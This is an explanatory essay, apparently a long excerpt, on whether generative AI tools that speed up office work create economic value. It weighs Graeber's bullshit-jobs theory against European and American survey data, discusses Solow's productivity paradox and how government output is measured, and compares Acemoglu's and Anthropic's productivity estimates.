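# Whether AI tools that speed up office work create value when the work itself is worth little

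## The question and the argument behind it

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude write, summarise and analyse text on request. They shorten many office tasks. Whether that makes a firm or a country richer is a separate question, because offices sell very little of what they write. A status report, a slide deck for an internal meeting or a compliance file has no market price to show what it is worth.

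In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees (summarised in Fortune, 2026), 42% said that regular use of AI saved them about eight hours a week. Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, found that about nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their own firm's productivity.

*Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in February 2026, set off a long thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Some posters took the executives' answers as a sign that it was still early for AI. One suggested instead that perhaps the tools do speed up the average office worker, but the work has no discernible economic value. The commenter credited the idea to the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued in *Bullshit Jobs*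 that many jobs are pointless even to the people who hold them. Another poster gave an example that recurred in the thread, a worker who now produces a report three times as fast although nobody reads it.

Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Much office work is worth little.
2. A tool that increases an output is worth only what the extra output is worth.
3. So a tool that speeds up office work is worth little, however large the measured speed-up.

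The second premise looks like simple arithmetic, and the result can even be negative. Suppose AI saves the writer of a report six hours. The report goes to 100 people who would each have spent an hour reading it, and the AI draft takes them 10% longer. The readers lose ten hours in total, so the office loses four hours overall.

The standard reply to the first premise is that no firm would keep paying for worthless work, since a competitor without that expense could undercut it. One poster in the thread argued more narrowly that dull paperwork can be worth something even if it usually goes unread. Banks file huge quantities of regulatory reports that nobody opens until there is a crash or a lawsuit, and then the reports need to be accurate.

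Another reply is that saved time has value even if the work is worthless. If a bank employs 300 people to write reports and a tool triples their speed, 100 of them can write the same number of reports while the other 200 do something else. The gain is whatever those 200 produce, regardless of what the reports are worth. But this holds only if the bank wants no more reports than before and there is something better for the 200 to do. If all 300 keep writing reports and produce three times as many, the original argument applies in full.

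### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement comes from words like "productive" and "worth", which people on both sides use for several different things.

*Output* is the quantity of work produced, whatever it is worth. An insurance clerk who closes twenty claims has an output of twenty claims, and a colleague who writes twenty memos that nobody needs has an output of twenty memos. For some offices even the quantity is hard to state. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) describes a toy company that designs and markets its toys from an American head office, while contractors in Asia make them and ship them straight to the shops. Triplett, who drafted the paper as chief economist of the agency that compiles US GDP, had no good answer to what should count as the head office's output.

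*Labour productivity* is output, or its money value, per hour worked. If the clerk closes the twenty claims in eight hours, labour productivity is 2.5 claims an hour, and a tool that lets the clerk close forty in that time raises it to 5. Counting in money can give a different result. Suppose a tax preparer finishes one return an hour and charges $200 for it. If AI lets the preparer and every rival finish two an hour, and the price falls to $100, the preparer still brings in $200 an hour despite finishing twice as many returns.

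Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thinks something like this may already be hiding AI's gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, quotes his view that what AI makes abundant will probably become less valuable too. This is true of the preparer's revenue but less clearly true of national statistics, because statistical agencies divide sales by a price index to estimate real output. An index that recorded the fall in price from $200 to $100 would show that output had doubled. The statistics miss the gain only where the index misses the fall in price, which, as Triplett explained, makes measured growth too low. Customers who now pay $100 are better off whatever the index shows.

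A firm's *value added* is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. GDP is the sum of value added across the whole economy. A design consultancy that bills $1 million and spends $300,000 on rent, software and printing has a value added of $700,000, from which it pays its staff and owners. An internal report changes that figure only if it helps the consultancy sell more or buy less. If AI lets staff write twice as many internal reports in the same hours, with no effect on sales or purchases, value added stays at $700,000 and value added per hour doesn't change either. An executive at that firm could truthfully report that staff are busy and working faster, and that AI has had no effect on productivity.

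*Marginal value* is the value of one more unit of an output, as opposed to the average value of all units. A shop manager can use a monthly sales report to reorder stock, and a weekly report might catch a shortage sooner. Daily reports would probably go unopened, so the extra ones would have no marginal value, even though the reports as a whole are well worth having.

The second premise is about marginal value, while the first is usually read as a claim about whole jobs, so the two fit together less neatly than the numbered list suggests. For example, a firm that stopped paying its staff would soon have none, so the monthly payroll run is worth a great deal, but a second run in the same month would be worth nothing. The sceptical argument could therefore hold even in an office full of valuable work, as long as the next report, written only because AI made it quicker to write, is worth little.

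Triplett argued that firms computerised their most valuable tasks first, so as computers got cheaper, each later use was worth less than the ones before it. As a graduate student, Triplett took punched cards to the computer centre and waited for a turn on the machine; by 1998 Triplett had a desktop computer that sat idle until needed. Triplett saw no waste in this, because a use that is worth little can still be worth having when it costs almost nothing. The same is true of an AI draft that nobody would have paid a person to write.

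*Private benefit* is the gain to the person or firm that does the work or pays for it. *Social value* is the total gain to everyone, after subtracting gains taken from others. Suppose two agencies bid for a contract that would bring either of them a $20,000 profit, and one uses AI to polish its bid and wins. Its private benefit is $20,000. If the other agency would have done the job just as well, that agency is $20,000 poorer, and the social value of the polish is zero, or slightly negative after the cost of the software. Triplett raised the same worry about computers, because some of the gains to individual firms came at other firms' expense and so added nothing to the economy as a whole.

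### Solow's paradox and the explanation from delay

Economists have seen a technology spread widely without any apparent effect on productivity figures before. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book about American manufacturing, Robert Solow (1987) observed that everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan. He wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (*New York Times Book Review*, 12 July 1987, p. 36, according to the blog Stand-Up Economist). By Triplett's figures, US labour productivity growth fell from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% a year afterwards.

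The usual explanation is that the gains arrive late. The best-known version is the economic historian Paul David's comparison of computers with electricity. As Triplett recounts, David found that electrification did nothing for productivity growth in American factories before the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Owners saw no profit in scrapping serviceable mills that ran on water or steam, so they waited for them to wear out. Factories also had to change their layout and retrain their workers before electricity raised productivity. On this account, the technology is as good as people think, but the changes needed to use it well take time.

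Triplett did not accept David's analogy between computers and electricity. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in the technology's fourth decade. Cheap computers had also replaced the old calculating machines almost at once, so there was no equivalent of the old mills whose slow replacement had delayed the gains from electricity. The argument is good, but events went against it. Triplett published in May 1998, in the middle of what turned out to be a boom in productivity growth. The gains that people had been told to wait for did arrive, but this does not prove David's explanation, since something other than slow reorganisation could have caused them.

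Many economists now say that AI's productivity gains will take time to appear. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called the present situation a "redux" of Solow's paradox and argued that high hopes for a technology and poor recent productivity figures can both be correct while an economy restructures. Aakash Kalyani, who worked with Ozkan on the St. Louis study, told Lichtenberg that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread. The study covered some 490,000 earnings calls, in which company executives talk to investors, and about 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity were about gains still to come. That is consistent with a delay, but also with the gains never coming.

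The official figures do not settle the question either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, US output per hour rose by a respectable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But output per hour, or labour productivity, rises whenever firms buy their workers more equipment. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, gives the example of a construction worker who trades a shovel for an excavator. Economists remove this effect by using total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, including machines and software. That measure has grown much more slowly recently.

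In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. The model estimated a 57% chance that the US was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 based on labour productivity, but only a 21% chance based on total factor productivity. The result was also unclear when they used only data up to 1997, in the early years of a productivity boom. They take this as grounds for cautious optimism, but it is weak evidence, because an unclear result would also be expected if little were changing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before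 generative AI spread.

Carollo and colleagues also note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which suggests that its use may be too limited to show in the statistics, apart from any delay or worthless work. Triplett gave the same reason for computers in the first of his seven explanations for Solow's paradox, arguing that they were too small a part of the economy to show. An input that accounts for 1% of costs and grows by 20% a year adds only 0.2 of a percentage point to growth, roughly the contribution researchers estimated for computers in the 1980s. Light use of AI could produce the same flat figures today even if all of that use were worthwhile.

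Further down the same list, Triplett separated the view that the gains will come if you "wait a bit" from the view that computers are not as productive as people think. The Hacker News argument is nearer to the second, but it faults the work rather than the tool. Triplett's examples were of tools that disappointed: abandoned software projects, upgrades that made old tasks slower, and hours lost relearning commands. In the Hacker News argument, the tool can work perfectly and produce an equally good report in a third of the time, but nobody wanted the report. More training, better software or ten more years will not help, because the report will still have no reader.

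The two explanations lead to opposite advice. If the gains are late, firms should keep investing and reorganise faster, but if the extra output is worth little, they may already have spent too much. The explanations also predict different results for firms that have finished rebuilding their work around AI. These firms should have higher sales or lower costs if the gains were delayed, and neither if the extra output is worthless, however heavily their staff use the tools.

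The explanations could overlap in one way. Factories themselves changed during the long wait for electricity to raise productivity, and offices might spend their own wait working out which reports nobody reads and dropping them. Productivity would then rise late, as the delay account predicts, and AI would probably get the credit, although a firm could stop writing those reports tomorrow without AI.

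## Whether much office work is worth little

David Graeber popularized the idea that much office work is worthless. In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, Graeber (2013) noted that the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that technology would cut the working week to fifteen hours by the end of the century. Graeber thought the technology had arrived but the working week had stayed long because pointless new jobs had filled the time that machines saved. His examples included corporate law, human resources, public relations and telemarketing, and he suspected that many people in these fields privately agreed with him.

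Graeber later admitted that the essay rested on a hunch. Hundreds of people wrote in to confirm it, and he developed it into a theory in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018). He defines a bullshit job as paid work "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious that even the employee cannot justify its existence", although the employee has to pretend otherwise. Cleaning an office for low wages does not count, because the office needs cleaning and the cleaner knows it.

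Graeber sorted these jobs into five types, and the New Statesman gave examples of most of them:

- Flunkies make someone else feel important. An example is an assistant to a manager who has no need of one.
- Goons push their employer's interests on other people, as lobbyists and telemarketers do.
- Duct tapers repair the damage that careless superiors cause. An office example would be an analyst who spends every Friday correcting the director's spreadsheets.
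- Box tickers produce evidence that an organisation is doing something. Performance managers are the New Statesman's example.
- Taskmasters supervise people who don't need it, or invent work for them. Many middle managers fall under this heading.

These types are not worthless in the same way. The analyst's corrections are useful as long as the director keeps making mistakes, and a good telemarketer earns the employer money.

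Graeber's main numerical evidence was a British poll in which YouGov, using phrases from his essay, asked workers whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. YouGov's *More than a third of British workers say their job is making...* reports that 37% answered no in 2015, 50% answered yes and 13% were unsure. A Dutch firm, Schouten & Nelissen, got a figure of 40% in the Netherlands. Graeber had expected about 20%, and he declared the theory "overwhelmingly confirmed".

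The polls he used did not show which occupations the 37% came from, so he inferred them. He argued that practically no nurse, bus driver or plumber would call the job pointless, and that shop and restaurant staff rarely would, so most of the 37% must work in offices.

That inference turned out to be wrong. When YouGov repeated the question nine years later with 5,889 workers, it could break the answers down by industry. YouGov's *Overall, one third of Britons say their job is not making a...* put the total at 33%. The figure was 53% in financial services, as Graeber would have predicted, but it was also 53% in retail and 50% in hospitality and leisure. YouGov asked the same question in the United States in 2015, and its *24% of American workers say that their job does not make a...* found that 75% of workers with household incomes above $80,000 saw their work as meaningful, compared with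 49% of those with household incomes below $40,000.

Graeber also claimed that people could stop doing at least half of all work without any real difference. He based this partly on a report that American office workers spent 46% of their time on email, administrative tasks, interruptions and wasteful meetings. He also counted jobs that support pointless ones, such as cleaning the offices of a useless firm. If 37% of jobs are pointless and 37% of the other 63% support them, the total is about 60%. The first argument fails because people who spend the morning on email have not said that the email is pointless. The second fails because a cleaner who thinks the job is useless is already among the 37%, and one who thinks it is useful does not have a bullshit job by Graeber's definition.

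### Larger surveys

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021) made both of these objections in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* and then tested the theory on much better data. They used the European Working Conditions Survey, for which interviewers question a representative sample of workers in their homes. Respondents said how often they had "the feeling of doing useful work", on a five-point scale from always to never. The researchers counted a job as useless if the answer was "rarely" or "never". After leaving out the self-employed, they had 21,536 people from 28 countries for 2005 and nearly 30,000 for each of 2010 and 2015.

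Only 4.8% of employees had useless jobs by this measure in 2015, down from 5.5% in 2010 and 7.2% in 2005. Graeber had written that the number was rising rapidly. (The article's text gives 7.8% for 2005, but its counts of respondents work out to 7.2%.)

The pattern across occupations also contradicts Graeber. The share of workers who felt their jobs were useless was highest, at 15.2%, among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. It was 11.8% for assemblers, 9.7% for refuse collectors and similar workers, and 8.1% for cleaners. It was much lower in office jobs, at 1.9% for business and administration professionals and 2.8% for general clerks. In financial services it was 4.9%, almost exactly the average. Graeber was right about teachers and nurses, who rarely felt their jobs were useless, and about sales workers, who felt this more than most, at 7.7%.

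In *Socially Useless Jobs*, economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent used data from the International Social Survey Program, in which workers respond to the statement "My job is useful to society". In 2015, more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries responded. About 8% disagreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and close to 75% agreed. The share who disagreed was 11% in business and 3% in the public sector.

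They also found no upward trend. The share was 12% in 1989, 10% in 1997, 10% in 2005 and 8% in 2015, so if anything it has fallen. They originally reported 6% for both 1989 and 2005, but Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Corrigendum*, traced those figures to a coding error and corrected them.

Their results by occupation fit Graeber's account better, though. More than 14% of sales, marketing and public relations professionals thought their jobs useless to society, as did more than 14% of finance managers. Assemblers and machine operators were close behind, and economists were also among the twenty occupations with the highest shares. The phrase "to society" may account for part of the difference from Soffia and colleagues' results, since a marketing manager can be sure that a campaign helped the client but doubt that it helped anyone else.

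American data provide the best support for Graeber's list of occupations. The sociologist Simon Walo analysed a 2015 survey that asked 1,811 workers how often they felt that their job was useful and that it did some good for their community or for society. About 19% answered "never" or "rarely". *New research validates "bullshit jobs" theory* (Dolan, 2023) gives shares ranging from 4.6% in education and libraries to 31.7% in transportation and material moving, which is mostly not office work.

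Walo then compared workers with equally routine jobs, equal freedom at work and equally good managers. The University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* reports that, in this comparison, people in sales or in business and finance were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless. Managers and office assistants were 1.6 to 1.9 times as likely.

Walo's result is compatible with the European results because it adjusts for working conditions. Suppose warehouse workers often feel useless because their work is monotonous and their supervisors are rude. Adjusting for monotony and bad supervision removes the part of their doubt that is due to those conditions, and desk workers, whose conditions are better, then stand out. So the result suggests that something about finance or sales, beyond the working conditions, makes people doubt that their work is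 useful. It does not show that office workers are the largest group of doubters, and the sample of 1,811 people averages only about 86 in each of 21 occupational groups, too few for precise comparisons.

The latest European survey shows no sign that workers' sense of doing useful work has collapsed since 2015. Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, based *Good news on job quality for expanding European workforce* on 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries in 2024. Its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026) reports that more than 80% of EU workers find their work useful. The remaining fifth or so is not comparable with the 4.8% for 2015, because it probably includes people who answered "sometimes", whom Soffia and colleagues counted as having useful jobs.

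### Why the answers range from 5% to 37%

Differences between countries and years explain little of this range, since it appears within Britain in a single year. The fourth figure below, which Soffia and colleagues cite, comes from Fabian Dekker, who used a different item from the same European survey.

| Source, 2015 data | What workers judged | Answer that counted as "useless" | Share in Britain |
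|---|---|---|---|
| Soffia and colleagues | whether they had the feeling of doing useful work | rarely or never | 5.6% (with Ireland) |
| Dur and van Lent | "My job is useful to society" | disagree | 10% |
| YouGov | whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | no | 37% |
| Dekker | "I doubt the importance of my work" | having such doubts | 9% |

Most of the gap probably comes from how high a standard each question sets. A clerk who handles orders for a plumbers' merchant can see that the plumbers get their pipes, and so has the feeling of doing useful work. The same clerk may hesitate to call the job "useful to society", and could easily say it doesn't make "a meaningful contribution to the world" without thinking it pointless. Soffia and colleagues object to YouGov's question because a job can be useful to a customer, a neighbourhood or a family without doing anything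 for the world.

The results also depend on which answers a survey offers and how they are grouped. YouGov offered yes, no and don't know. In the European survey, people who only sometimes felt their work was useful were counted in the useful group. If Dur and van Lent had included the 17% who neither agreed nor disagreed, their figure would have risen from 8% to 25%.

Some respondents may also have answered dishonestly. A person with a bullshit job, in Graeber's sense, feels obliged to pretend that it has a purpose. Some would presumably keep pretending to an interviewer in their living room, whereas YouGov's respondents answer online. Graeber doubted that lobbyists or financial consultants would answer a pollster honestly. This could make the European figure too low, but such dishonesty would have to be very common to explain the gap between 5% and 37%.

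An estimate that 5% to 10% of people think their whole job is useless is more believable than an estimate of 37%. But AI tools speed up tasks, and a job can contain many useless tasks without being useless. An accountant who spends two days a week on reports that nobody wants and three days on tax returns would probably tell an interviewer that the work feels useful most of the time, so the 4.8% figure would leave out the 40% of that accountant's work that is useless.

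### Four things "worthless" can mean

So far the word has mostly stood for a worker's feeling. The argument about AI needs something else, because a firm does not earn less when its staff feel pointless unless they also work worse. People who call office work worthless may mean any of these:

- The worker feels that the work is useless.
- The employer would lose nothing if the work stopped.
- Society as a whole would lose nothing if the work stopped.
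- More of the work would add nothing, although the amount already done is worth having.

A job can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. Graeber's leading example is Kurt, who worked for a subcontractor of a subcontractor of a subcontractor of the German military. When a soldier moved two rooms down the hall, Kurt drove a rental car up to 500 kilometres to pack up the soldier's computer, then unpacked it after a colleague from another firm had carried it to the new room. Kurt estimated that this took two people six to ten hours between them, about fifteen pages of forms and 400 euros of public money. Kurt thought the job was absurd, and society would have been better off if the soldier had carried the computer. But Kurt's employer was paid for every trip, so a tool that filled in the forms faster would have raised its profit.

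A payroll clerk may well find the monthly pay run pointless, but the firm and its staff depend on it. Running the same payroll twice would add nothing, so the whole benefit of a faster tool comes from what the clerk does with the time it saves.

Analysts write market summaries whenever a government publishes inflation figures. The first good summary saves investors time, but the hundredth tells them almost nothing new, so its social value is close to zero. The bank that pays for it may still need it to keep clients from moving to a rival. The analyst may enjoy writing it, but that doesn't prove the work is valuable. In the 2024 YouGov poll, 14% of British workers found their job fulfilling although they thought it made no difference to the world.

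Software that each firm writes for itself is harder to classify. Suppose twenty insurers each spend $500,000 on a program that calculates the same figure for the same regulator. Each insurer needs its program, and the programmers know it. Yet nineteen of the twenty programs are duplicates, and the insurers could save up to $9.5 million of the $10 million by sharing one. If AI halves the cost of writing code, they save $5 million without sharing anything. That reduces the waste if the programmers have other worthwhile work to do, even though most of the code is still duplicated.

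Graeber's best-known test for usefulness doesn't distinguish the value of a whole occupation from the value of a little more of its work. In the 2013 essay he asked readers to imagine that everyone in an occupation vanished. He thought losing all nurses would be a catastrophe, but was not sure that humanity would suffer without lobbyists, actuaries or telemarketers. But a town that would be in serious trouble without accountants might still gain nothing from an extra set of accounts for each shop.

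### Reports that nobody reads

Unread reports are often worthless, but some are worth having because someone might need them later. Economists call this *option value*, the value of being able to use something if the need arises. A fire extinguisher has option value even if no one ever uses it.

Suppose a bank officer spends $200 worth of time recording why the bank sold a customer a particular investment. There is a 1 in 500 chance that the customer sues, in which case a good record saves the bank $400,000. On average the record is worth $400,000 ÷ 500, or $800, which leaves the bank $600 ahead. Because nobody opens the file in 499 cases out of 500, the officer might reasonably conclude that the work is useless, but would be wrong about its value to the bank. Whether society also gains depends on whether the bank's saving is simply the customer's loss.

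Suppose AI cuts the cost of a record from $200 to $60. If the drafts are as reliable as the officer's own, the bank gains $140 on each. But the record has to be accurate on the one day somebody opens it. If one draft in ten contains an error that ruins it as evidence, the average value of a record drops from $800 to $720, and the bank still gains $60. If three in ten do, the value drops to $560, and the bank is $100 worse off than before. The bank breaks even at an error rate of 17.5%.

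The bank would also have trouble finding out which side of that line it was on. Errors in a weekly sales report come to light because people use it, whereas errors in a file that nobody reads can pile up for years before a lawsuit exposes them. Nor would it help to write more records, since three accounts of the same sale do not make a lawsuit three times as likely or a defence three times as strong. (Some records also serve as proof that a person thought the decision through, and a machine's draft is poor proof of that.)

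An unread report has option value only if some realistic event would make someone open it and reading it would then improve a decision. A slide deck about last quarter's team-building day probably meets neither condition.

### What workers can judge

Graeber knew that he was treating workers' feelings about their jobs as evidence of the jobs' social value. He argued that social value exists but nobody has found a good way to measure it, so the worker's own opinion is the best guide available. *The Plague of Pointless Work*, The Nation's review of his book, called this reliance on subjective impressions the book's major weakness.

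Graeber's position is sound for some facts. An employee who spends 80% of the day designing cat memes, to use his example, knows this better than any manager does. Dur and van Lent found evidence that workers notice when they have little to do. The share of workers who call their jobs useless rises somewhat in recessions, when firms tend to keep more staff than they need until business recovers.

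Workers are less reliable judges of their work's value when the benefit appears elsewhere. Graeber conceded that banks sometimes split up tasks so that staff cannot see how their part fits in, although he thought most employees learn what is going on within a year or two. But the officer with the investment records could learn everything about the bank and still never see the lawsuit.

Workers' sense that their job is useless is also linked to things that have little to do with what they produce. Soffia and colleagues compared usefulness ratings with nearly 60 features of people's jobs. The strongest correlation, 0.32 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was with having a boss who respects you, followed by being able to apply your own ideas. These correlations are modest, and people who feel useless may judge their bosses more harshly. But if bad management does cause some of the feeling,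 a kinder manager could make a team feel that the reports it writes are more useful, even if the reports stayed the same. Graeber wanted to rule this out, because otherwise the same job could be pointless one day and worthwhile the next, depending on the worker's mood.

Walo accepts that such a study cannot prove any kind of work truly useless, and Dur and van Lent make no claim about how much labour is wasted. The surveys are evidence against the idea that huge numbers of office workers secretly think their whole jobs are pointless. They provide almost no evidence about marginal value, because nobody asked respondents what would happen if they produced a third more or a third less of the same thing.

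A firm can test directly whether a report is useful by not sending it for a month and counting how many people ask where it is. For a weekly sales summary, this is probably better evidence than any questionnaire. But the same test would lead a manager to scrap investment records by mistake, because nobody asks for them in most months.

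## How wages stand in for the value of office work

When office work has no price, economists who want a national figure for its value usually use what the work cost, and most of that cost is wages. A manager can test the value of one report by holding it back for a month and seeing who complains, but nobody can do that for every office in a country.

### Office work in the national accounts

Statisticians put no value on most reports that a firm writes for its own use, so these reports, like the design consultancy's internal ones, affect GDP only if they help the firm sell more or buy less. (Software is an exception. Statisticians treat a program that a firm writes for itself as an investment and value it at roughly what it cost to write.) The effect on GDP is the same if the firm buys the report from outside. If a furniture maker pays a consultancy $100,000 for a market study, the consultancy's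 value added rises by $100,000 and the furniture maker's falls by $100,000, so GDP stays the same unless the study helps to sell furniture. A pointless report in a private firm therefore adds nothing to GDP, and its cost comes out of the firm's profit.

Government offices don't sell their work, so statisticians traditionally valued their output at what it cost to run them. Suppose a benefits office employs 100 clerks at £40,000 each and settles 200,000 claims a year. If AI lets 80 clerks settle the same number, the office becomes more efficient, but its cost falls from £4 million to £3.2 million and its recorded output falls by the same 20%. Because output and input are the same number, valuing output this way forces measured productivity growth in government to be zero, as ab Iorwerth (2006) pointed out in *How to Measure Government Productivity*. Under this method, a pointless report written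 in a government office adds its full cost to GDP.

In December 2003 Britain's National Statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson to find a better way to measure government output. Britain had begun to replace some of the cost figures with direct counts in the late 1990s. *Measurement of UK government output and productivity for the national accounts* (Atkinson, 2005) set out principles for such counts and made specific proposals for health, education, public order and social protection. A direct measure counts what a service does, such as pupils taught or claims settled, and adjusts the count for quality. Under this measure, the benefits office's output would stay at 200,000 claims and its output per clerk would rise by 25%.

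According to *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (2009), an article from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the better methods added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of British government output between 1995 and 2005.

Measured output still depends on costs, because statisticians add unlike activities together by weighting each one by its unit cost. A £5,000 operation counts for a hundred times as much as a £50 appointment. As a result, a saving can still appear as a fall in output. Suppose an agency settles 10,000 cases by interview at £50 each and 10,000 online at £10 each, for a weighted output of £600,000. The next year, 5,000 of the interviews move online. The same 20,000 people get the same decisions, but the weighted output falls by a third, to £400,000.

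ONS's *National Statistician's independent review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) keeps Atkinson's principles as the basis for measuring public services, which account for about 20% of British GDP. But it addresses this problem by recommending equal cost weights for services that are worth the same but cost different amounts, starting with health care in spring 2025. If interviews and online cases carried the same weight, the agency's measured output would not change. A clerk's letter and an AI draft that does the same job would be an obvious case for the same treatment, although somebody has to decide that the two are equally good.

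Other recommendations cover results as well as costs. The ONS proposed adjusting the output of benefit offices for fraud and error, and the output of courts for delays (weighted 60%) and reoffending (40%). For preventive services, it suggested further work on a value calculated by multiplying the cost of the later service by the reduction in the chance of needing it. The same calculation gave the bank's investment records their value of $800 each. The output of defence and policing is harder to count, and the ONS reported progress there only in research. It also recommended including the improvements in GDP when Britain adopts the 2025 international rules for national accounts.

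A direct count of output doesn't show whether a service is worth having. If a department processes forms that serve no purpose, the count still goes up when AI helps it process more of them.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy start from individual tasks. Most of them rest on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which economists call Hulten's theorem:

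economy-wide gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the proportional cost saving in that task)

In a hypothetical economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion, writing memos accounts for 2% of GDP and handling insurance claims for 3%. AI cuts the cost of memos by 30% and the cost of claims by 10%, and it affects nothing else. The gain in total factor productivity is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.009, or 0.9% of GDP. The economy saves $6 billion on memos and $3 billion on claims.

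The formula does not account for where the saved $9 billion goes. Hulten could leave that out because he assumed an efficient, competitive economy, in which firms have already moved workers and money to wherever they bring in the most. An extra hour of a given worker's time is then worth about the same in every use, so the freed hours are worth their cost wherever they end up. The result is exact only for small changes, because large ones alter prices and shares of GDP, which the simple version holds fixed.

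### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to produce the best-known cautious forecast. He needed a share of GDP and a cost saving, and he calculated each from two parts.

Acemoglu based his estimate of the share of work that AI could affect on data from Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked the AI model GPT-4 to judge over 19,000 tasks in a US catalogue of occupations called O*NET. He counted a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of its activities. The exposed tasks came to 20% when weighted by each occupation's share of total US wages, and he assumed they made up the same share of GDP.

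Firms won't use AI for every task it can do, because on some tasks it would cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years. Their estimate covered only computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied it to all AI because he had no better estimate, and admitted that this was "not innocuous". On that assumption, since the exposed tasks account for 20% of GDP, the tasks that firms could profitably automate account for 0.23 × 0.20 = 4.6% of GDP.

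For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. Office professionals finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and customer service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14% faster, so he used 27%. But wages are only part of what it costs to produce something. In the industries concerned labour makes up 53.5% of costs, so a 27% saving on labour is a 14.4% saving overall. The result is:

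0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is about 0.064% a year. Acemoglu called it an upper bound, partly because it ignores the cost of reorganising firms around AI. He also thought AI would save less on tasks where success is hard to measure, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. His guess of a 7% saving on those tasks lowers the total gain to 0.53%. His sorting method classed most writing as easy for AI, so report writing generally kept the full 27% saving.

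Adding an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8% faster raised the result only to 0.89%. But the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and current models can do far more, so 27% is probably too low now.

### Anthropic's calculation

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the same theorem to records of how people use its model. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI and cost $55 in wages. Claude estimated that AI saved about 80% of the time overall, 87% for invoices and memos, and about 95% for compiling information from reports.

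Tamkin and McCrory then weighted each task by its occupation's share of all US wages and by the share of the occupation's working time spent on it, which Claude also estimated. They assumed that the whole economy would take up AI within ten years, and they counted no gain for tasks missing from their data. On these assumptions, AI would add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity, about as much as its average growth since 2019. The equivalent gain in total factor productivity is 1.08% a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.064%.

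Claude's time estimates are somewhat informative. For 1,000 real software tasks, their rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But that test covered only how long work takes without AI. Claude could not observe the time users spent checking and correcting a draft after the conversation ended. Users also presumably bring Claude the work it does well, so the time saved in those cases may not apply every time someone does the same kind of task.

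In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate to account for failed attempts, multiplying the saving on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded, again in Claude's judgement. The estimate fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations on its website and to 1.0 for traffic that comes mostly from businesses.

The cut-off for including tasks affects the estimate even more than the allowance for failure. From the new sample of a million conversations, Anthropic used only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. Including every task it had data for, down to those with 15 appearances, would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. Anthropic explained that it chose the cut-off because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, so it is hard to count the match as further evidence for that figure.

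### Where the two estimates part

Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.66% over ten years, and Tamkin and McCrory estimate roughly 10.8%, about sixteen times as much. In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) attributes the whole gap to the time saved per task, on the view that both estimates cover 18% to 20% of wages. Time savings explain most of the gap but probably not all of it. If tasks worth 18% of wages each took 80% less time, Tamkin and McCrory's formula would give a labour productivity gain of about 29% over ten years, but they reported 18%. At the typical saving of 80%, their result implies that AI speeds up tasks worth about 11% of wages.

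| Input | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4.6% (20% before the test for profitability) | about 11%, implied by their result |
| Time saved on each task | 27% | about 80% |
| Number that enters the formula | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.6 |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | about 10.8% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about six in the saving per task and about 2.4 in the share of work they count. Acemoglu excluded three-quarters of the exposed tasks as unprofitable, whereas Anthropic took people's use of Claude as evidence that it was worth using.

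The 1.61 in the table is the natural logarithm of five. Saving 80% of the time makes a task five times as fast, and Tamkin and McCrory used the logarithm of that speedup, where Acemoglu's approach would have used 0.80. The choice hardly matters for small savings (0.31 against 0.27 for a 27% saving), but here the logarithm doubles the result.

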